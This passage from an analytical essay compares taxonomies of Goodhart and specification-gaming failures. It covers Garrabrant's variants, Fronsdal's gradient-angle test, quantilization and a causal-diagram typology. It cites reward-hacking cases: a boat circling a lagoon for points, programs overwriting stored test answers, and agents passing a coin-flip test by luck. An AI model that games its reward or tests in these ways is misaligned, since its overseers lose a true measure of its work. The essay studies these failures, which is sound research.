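Compilers have continued to sort cases by location. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman's collection, contains 26 stories from across machine learning. It separates programs that game a training signal from programs that break the intended constraints of their training environment, much as Lehman and his colleagues separated bad fitness functions from bugs, and it describes its categories as "somewhat overlapping". Krakovna, who had earlier mapped the four variants, is a co-author. The choice to sort by location may only mean that it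 is a convenient way to arrange stories.

The two schemes would be easy to compare properly. Several people could independently sort the same fifty cases by variant and by location, then count how often they agreed under each scheme.

### Cases with several mechanisms

A defender of the taxonomy could object that this test is unfair. Manheim and Garrabrant described the categories as mechanisms and wrote that the variants "often occur together". On this view, a case that fits two variants doesn't make the taxonomy defective, just as a patient with two diseases doesn't make a list of diseases defective.

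Ofria's experiment supports this defence. Randomizing the test inputs fixed the first failure, but organisms that performed the useful tasks only some of the time could then pass by luck. This second failure was regressional, because he was now selecting by a noisy test. Someone who had the variants in mind might have predicted that a noisy test, applied to enough mutants, would let through some that replicated fast.

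The regressional variant also fits the coin-flip task that Prasad and his colleagues gave to AI agents. Garrabrant's remedy for this variant, a second measurement, would expose the lucky guesses. None of the five cases in the table is mainly regressional, partly because Krakovna kept only clear hacks, and regressional failures usually just look like poor results.

Allowing several labels is reasonable. Thaman recorded every category that applied to a run and chose the main one by a fixed rule. But people also need to be able to say when a label doesn't apply. In most of the catalogued cases, a researcher selected a program and the program then acted, so one can nearly always argue for both the extremal and causal labels. If most cases get both, we can't learn much from the labels about how the cases differ.

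Fronsdal offered a more exact test for two of the variants. It compares the direction training should take to improve the proxy with the direction that would improve the goal. If the directions differ at all, there is a regressional effect. If the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees for some stretch of training, there is an extremal effect, because small steps that raise the proxy then lower the goal. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points. Its performance on new data improved for the first ten passes through those points, then got worse as the angle went above 90 degrees.

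Applying this test to a catalogued case requires knowing how performance on the goal changed during training, which the catalogues rarely record. We know how many points the boat scored at the end, but not whether it got better at racing before it found the lagoon. So part of the difficulty comes from the records, not the taxonomy. Under this test, every case also counts as regressional, since the proxy and the goal always differ somewhat.

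Another possible defence is that variants lead to general remedies, while locations lead only to patches. Quantilization is a good test of this, because Krakovna and Kumar recommended it for extremal problems. In the boat race, a quantilizer based on human play would probably have worked, because most of the top tenth of human runs would presumably still be races. But it would probably also have avoided the Qbert bug, which is classed as causal on the map, since human players would hardly ever trigger it. It would have done little for Sims, whose case is extremal, because he had no walking creatures to start from, and the top tenth of random creatures might well have been the ones that fell farthest. Whether quantilization helps in these cases depends on whether trustworthy examples exist, which we can't learn from the variant.

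### A typology based on causal diagrams

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presented a later scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis that tried to cover every cause of Goodhart failures. It starts from a diagram with arrows from what you change to what you want, and from what you want to what you measure. You can be wrong about which arrows exist (*structure*), how one quantity depends on another (*function*) or how chance enters (*randomness*). Each error can arise because you were wrong from the start, because the world changed after you learned the diagram, or because your own action made the diagram wrong, which gives nine combinations.

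A person can check structure, function and randomness in that order and stop at the first mistake, so in principle each failure gets one main label. Mateusz also placed Garrabrant's variants in the scheme. Causal Goodhart is an error of structure, extremal Goodhart is an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when the world has changed since the learning took place. Regressional Goodhart occurs when an action affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. This last placement doesn't fit the parent who picks the top school in a league table, because the school already had its lucky score and the parent's choice didn't affect it.

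The scheme classifies the five cases more consistently than the four variants do, but it treats four of them as errors of structure. Sims overlooked an arrow from height to distance, and the GenProg researchers overlooked one from the candidate programs to the stored answers. Ofria overlooked one from the test inputs to replication, and Qbert's programmers overlooked one from certain moves to millions of points. The boat race is probably an error of function, because OpenAI knew that targets gave points but misjudged how many points a boat could collect without racing. Mateusz left reward hacking as a subject for further work. The designer of any of these systems would still have to examine the objective, the code or the test to find out which arrow was missing.
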